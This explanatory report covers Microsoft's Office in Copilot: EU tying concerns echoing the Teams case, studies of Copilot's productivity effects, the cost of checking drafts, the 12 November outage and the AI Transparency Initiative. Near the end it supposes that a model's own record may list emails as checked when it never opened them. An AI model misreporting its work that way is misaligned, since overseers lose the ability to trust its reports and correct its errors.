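Microsoft has bundled a newer product with Office before, and the European Commission objected. In 2020, the workplace chat company Slack complained about Microsoft including Teams with Office. Slack had to win over people who already had Teams without having chosen it. In June 2024, the Commission reached the preliminary view that the bundling was tying, which means using a dominant product to push customers towards another one.

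The case ended in September 2025 without a fine. Microsoft made binding promises to sell its suites without Teams at a lower price, to let competing products work better with its software, and to let customers take their Teams data elsewhere.

Office in Copilot raises a similar question, but a competitor would find it harder to argue that Microsoft forces the full Copilot on businesses. They pay separately for it and can buy Office without it, as they do for more than nine in ten seats. The argument would be stronger for Copilot Chat, which employees get through the Microsoft 365 subscription whether or not they asked for it, much as they got Teams. It would also be stronger for home plans, which include Copilot unless the subscriber finds the Classic version.

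Copilot now has the real Word, Excel and PowerPoint editors beside the conversation, and Anthropic or Google could also complain if Claude or Gemini can't have them on fair terms. During the Teams case, Microsoft offered to let products that compete with Teams host the web versions of the Office programs, as Teams does. It isn't clear that an AI assistant would count as one.

Microsoft's best defence is probably that customers benefit from having the editor and the assistant together, and that competition among assistants is fierce. ChatGPT and Claude were already ahead of Copilot, whereas Slack was trying to hold off Teams, which came with the Office software nearly every workplace already had. A regulator would need to show that the bundle could shut ChatGPT and Claude out, which is difficult while they are growing this fast.

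The European Commission doesn't appear to have opened a tying case over Office in Copilot. The Australian, Italian and British cases over home subscribers' prices are consumer protection cases. Slack's complaint took three years to become a formal investigation and another two to settle, so a case about Copilot could easily come after most companies have chosen their AI assistant.

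## Whether Copilot helps people work and how far it can be relied on

No independent study of Office in Copilot has appeared yet, since a proper trial takes months. Microsoft's figures show growth in daily Copilot users but don't measure whether those people get more done.

The tests journalists published earlier in 2026 were small and came before the new editor. Endicott (2026), in *Copilot and Gemini crushed Microsoft Editor in my month‑long proofreading test*, ran articles through Copilot, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Editor, the proofreading tool in Word. Both AI assistants caught mistakes that Word missed. Proofreading is a favourable test for AI because the writer can judge each suggested correction in a second or two. Office Watch's *PowerPoint AI Images Tested* (2026) gave the same request to all four image models in PowerPoint and found that some produced good pictures while others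 kept failing.

The better evidence is about earlier versions of Copilot.

### An experiment with 7,137 workers

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large companies ran an experiment in which each company recruited staff and a randomly chosen half got a Copilot licence. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared the two halves using records from Outlook, Teams and Word, so the results don't depend on what people remembered or felt. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft and the fourth is at Harvard.

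*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the same team's first analysis, covered 56 companies in what was apparently the same experiment. The two papers are therefore not independent confirmations.

| Measure | Average effect of a licence | Effect for regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Time on email | 1.3 hours less a week | 3.6 hours less a week |
| Time to finish a Word document (first analysis) | 6% shorter | 12% shorter |
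| Time in meetings | No significant change | No significant change |

The first column includes the roughly one in ten licence holders who never used Copilot. The average licence holder used it in only 41% of the weeks. For email, "regular" means using Copilot in at least half the weeks.

The researchers used the random draw to calculate the second column, rather than comparing keen users with everyone else, because keen users may already have been faster with email. The two email figures imply that about 36% of people became regular users because they were given a licence. If all the savings came from that 36%, the whole group's average of 1.3 hours works out to 3.6 hours for each of them. That figure is likely somewhat high, since occasional users probably saved a little time too.

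A company that buys seats for everyone should plan with the lower figure, which comes to about 5.6 hours a month. At $30 a seat, that is roughly $5 an hour, which is cheap if people use the time well.

The estimated savings also depend on how email time is defined. The first analysis counted only the minutes spent reading messages, so it showed regular users saving only about half an hour a week. The later paper counted whole sessions in Outlook, which appear to include short gaps between messages. Someone who glances at the inbox every ten minutes while writing a report could therefore seem to spend all morning on email. Copilot users began to group their email into blocks, so some of the 3.6 hours saved may come from that change rather than from less email work. The grouping is still useful, because it gave them about four more hours a week of uninterrupted time.

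For the document figure, Dillon and colleagues timed each Word document from its first edit until its author had made 90% of the edits. The average fell mainly because people with Copilot finished more short documents, while the number that took over a week hardly changed. If someone writes one document in four days and another in ten, the average is seven days. If Copilot leads them to write an extra memo in one day, the average falls to five, although neither of the original documents is ready any sooner.

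The researchers couldn't see what anyone wrote, so the experiment can't show whether the documents got better or worse.

### Two British government trials

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

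The Department for Business and Trade studied its own pilot of 1,000 licences in the same months and published a much cooler evaluation in 2025. Most of its users were satisfied too, at 72%. But the evaluators also watched a small number of staff do set tasks with and without Copilot:

| Task | Speed with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports and writing emails | Faster, though barely so for emails | Better |
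| Making slides in PowerPoint | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. The other trial asked people how much time they had saved, so the two mostly measured different things, although the department's finding was widely taken to contradict the other trial.

### Why people report savings that are hard to measure

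Questionnaires about Copilot usually ask people for their impressions. One in *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (2024) asks trial participants what impact they "feel" Copilot has had on a list of activities. To estimate how many minutes Copilot saved, people have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. They may also remember one summary that saved them from reading a long report better than three requests that produced nothing useful.

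People reporting how much time Copilot saves them also can't easily count its effect on other people's time. If Copilot saves a memo's author 26 minutes but makes the memo longer, and 20 colleagues each spend two more minutes reading it, the author can honestly report a saving even though the organisation loses 14 minutes overall.

Even when Copilot saves people time, they may not get more work done. They may spend the time on a longer break or a more careful second draft, and only the draft could improve the quality of their work. Dillon and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of documents people wrote. They suggest that meetings didn't get shorter because people can change how they handle their own inbox but need colleagues to agree before they can change a meeting. The typical worker in the experiment had just one close colleague with Copilot.

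Measurements, by contrast, can miss benefits that people notice. Computer records don't show that a dull task has become less tiring, or that someone writing in a second language now sends emails with more confidence. An employer may reasonably pay for these benefits, but should describe them as staff satisfaction rather than productivity.

### How much the old results still apply

These studies all cover the old Copilot, which couldn't yet edit files over several steps and ran on models several generations older than today's. Workers in the 66-company experiment also used it less in Excel and PowerPoint than in Teams.

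The British finding that Copilot makes Excel work slower and worse is probably out of date, because AI models have improved. OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a test based on work from 44 occupations, gives some idea of how much. Professionals compare two pieces of work, such as spreadsheets or slide decks, one by an AI model and one by a human expert, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the professionals rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2, and Copilot's current models are newer than that.

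GDPval doesn't test Copilot itself, which also has to find the right email and edit an existing workbook without breaking it. The test gives the model a clear assignment and all the files it needs, whereas real requests are often vague, such as "Can you sort out the Harbour Foods numbers?"

One result from the older studies may well still hold with the better models. In the 66-company experiment, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another. People's employer predicted their use of Copilot about twice as well as the time they had spent on email, meetings and documents. The researchers couldn't tell why, but they suspect training and management. If they are right, a company that buys the new Copilot and does nothing else could still end up near the bottom of that range.

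### The cost of checking

A quick Copilot draft saves no time if checking it takes as long as writing it by hand. The figures below are invented, and assume that each memo takes 60 minutes to write by hand or four minutes to draft with Copilot, including the request, and that each figure or claim in the draft takes three minutes to check.

| Memo | Draft | Checking | Corrections | Total | Time saved |
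|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update based on the manager's own notes | 4 min | 8 min | 3 min | 15 min | 45 min |
| Sales memo with 12 figures from a workbook | 4 min | 36 min | 10 min | 50 min | 10 min |
| Review with 18 claims from colleagues' emails and meetings | 4 min | 54 min | 10 min | 68 min | −8 min |

The first memo is quick to check because the manager already knows what it should say. To check the third, the manager has to find and read 18 passages, which they would have read anyway to write it by hand, and then compare each one with Copilot's wording.

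A faster model would hardly help the manager, who would still lose several minutes even if Copilot wrote the third draft instantly. Halving the time for each check would save 27 minutes and turn the loss into a gain of 19 minutes. The source citations in Word and the links to changed cells in Excel may therefore help a careful user more than a faster model would.

Skipping the check would save the manager 56 minutes a memo. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a draft is wrong and how much trouble the mistake causes. If one memo in ten contains an error that takes ten hours to fix, skipping the check loses an average of 60 minutes a memo, which is more than it saves. If only one in 100 does, the average loss is six minutes, and checking every memo wastes time. That holds only for memos where ten hours of work is the worst an error can cause, and not for one where a wrong delivery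 date could lose the customer.

Few users know which of these situations they are in. A team can find out by checking its first 20 or 30 drafts thoroughly and writing down the errors. The check needs repeating now and then, because Auto can send later drafts to a different model.

### The outage of 12 November

People can rely on Copilot only when it is available, and a Microsoft 365 outage made it unavailable five days before the Ignite keynote. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November to 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. It covered Thursday afternoon and the start of Friday in New York, and nearly all of Friday's working day in London. Some accounts give a shorter time, probably because services came back at different speeds. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*,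 reported that Microsoft was still working through the email backlog more than 30 hours after it started investigating.

Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook, suffered most. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) also lists Copilot, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive among the services affected.

The fault was in the gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and Exchange. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a July Windows update on those servers introduced a defect called lock contention. Parts of a program that need the same data must take turns, and under heavy load the queue can grow until managing it takes up all the server's time. The problem is worse on processors with more cores, and Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on machines with fewer. The update therefore passed the tests and ran without trouble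 for more than three months.

Three ordinary things coincided on 12 November: some servers were out of use, Teams traffic moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American usage was at its peak. In its preliminary report, Microsoft said that an unrelated problem the day before had taken out the servers, nearly 14% of the total. Its final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance.

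The failure then spread as the remaining servers took on more traffic. With 14 of every 100 servers missing, each of the other 86 has to carry about 16% more. If ten more stop, the remaining 76 each carry 32% more than usual, which makes the next failure more likely. Within two hours, over 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Waiting traffic immediately overloaded servers that came back. Microsoft's usual ways of undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one made months earlier, so its engineers had to write a new update that restored the old Windows code.

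Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* reported that Microsoft insisted AI had not caused the outage. The published explanation fits that, since operating systems had similar bugs long before anyone used AI to write code. AI could still make such failures more likely in future, because the defect appeared only under heavy load and Microsoft expects agents to increase it.

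At Ignite, Nadella called digital infrastructure the "dial tone for the world" and admitted that Microsoft had "work to do" on resilience. Kelly (2026) notes in *Satya Nadella issues apology to customers in wake of Microsoft 365 outage* that a similar outage had hit Microsoft 365 on 31 August. Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red" over the November failure, according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage*.

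According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), Microsoft's first warning to customers came about 20 minutes after the widespread trouble began, and the company plans better automatic notices by the end of the year. That would be a modest but useful improvement.

### When mail, files and Copilot fail together

An outage is a problem because so much stops at once, even though a full day without service is about 0.3% of a year and many companies that ran their own email servers had more downtime.

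The Harbour Foods account manager can still write the quarterly review in Word if only Copilot fails, or use Teams if only email fails. On 12 November, the manager might have lost email and Teams, along with Copilot and the files in OneDrive. Someone who had stopped keeping files organised because Copilot always found the right contract would have been especially stuck.

Some work can continue. The manager can still use desktop Word to open a file saved on the laptop, and can phone the warehouse if the number isn't only in Outlook. Switching to ChatGPT would help with writing but not with finding last week's email, because its Microsoft plugin has to get that email from the same Microsoft service. A company could reasonably keep offline copies of its current contracts and contact lists, and agree on a way to reach staff that doesn't depend on Microsoft 365.

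Agents that act on email have a further problem, because when a mail service fails, a delayed reply can look like no reply. Harbour Foods might confirm a delivery on Thursday evening, but the message might sit in a queue until Saturday. An Autopilot that comes back online before the message arrives could treat the customer as not having answered and prepare an unnecessary reminder. The reminder would do little harm, but cancelling the lorry because of the same error would do much more.

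Microsoft says all the queued business emails eventually arrived. Some messages to home users who hadn't used their mailbox for over 30 days bounced. The outage also weakened security for a while. Slashdot quotes a Neowin report that Microsoft's system for removing malicious emails after delivery was slower than usual, and that some people who clicked a link saw an option to skip the safety check.

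### Nadella on trust, and the AI Transparency Initiative

In the Ignite keynote, Nadella said that "by definition, you can't" trust such powerful technology. Constantin reports the remark alongside a project for checking what AI models do. In that context, it is an argument for outside checks on even good models, though it sounds strange from someone selling Copilot.

Microsoft (2026) announced the project, the AI Transparency Initiative, that day. It responds to a complaint that companies can see a lot of AI activity but often can't reconstruct what happened between a request and its result. Microsoft names Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars among more than 40 organisations taking part. They plan to develop open standards for such checks, and Microsoft will also increase its involvement in a similar effort on AI agents at NIST, the US standards institute.

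The news site AiSeek summarises the principles as See, Verify and Control in *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026). A company should be able to see an agent's instructions, permissions, model, sources and actions, and verify that record against one kept independently of the model. It should also keep control of its data and the evidence, even if it switches to another supplier's model.

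If Copilot gives Harbour Foods a delivery date of the 14th after the warehouse has moved it to the 16th, a good record would show whether Copilot missed the warehouse's second email or read it and got the date wrong. An independent copy of the record matters because the model's own account may list emails as checked when it never opened them. The IT department could then tell whether to fix the search or change the model.

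The record would not stop the wrong date from going out, though, and it can't show whether a judgement that looks sound in a memo actually is. Microsoft plans to build the work into Copilot, but according to AiSeek, the announcement doesn't show that any of it is available there yet.
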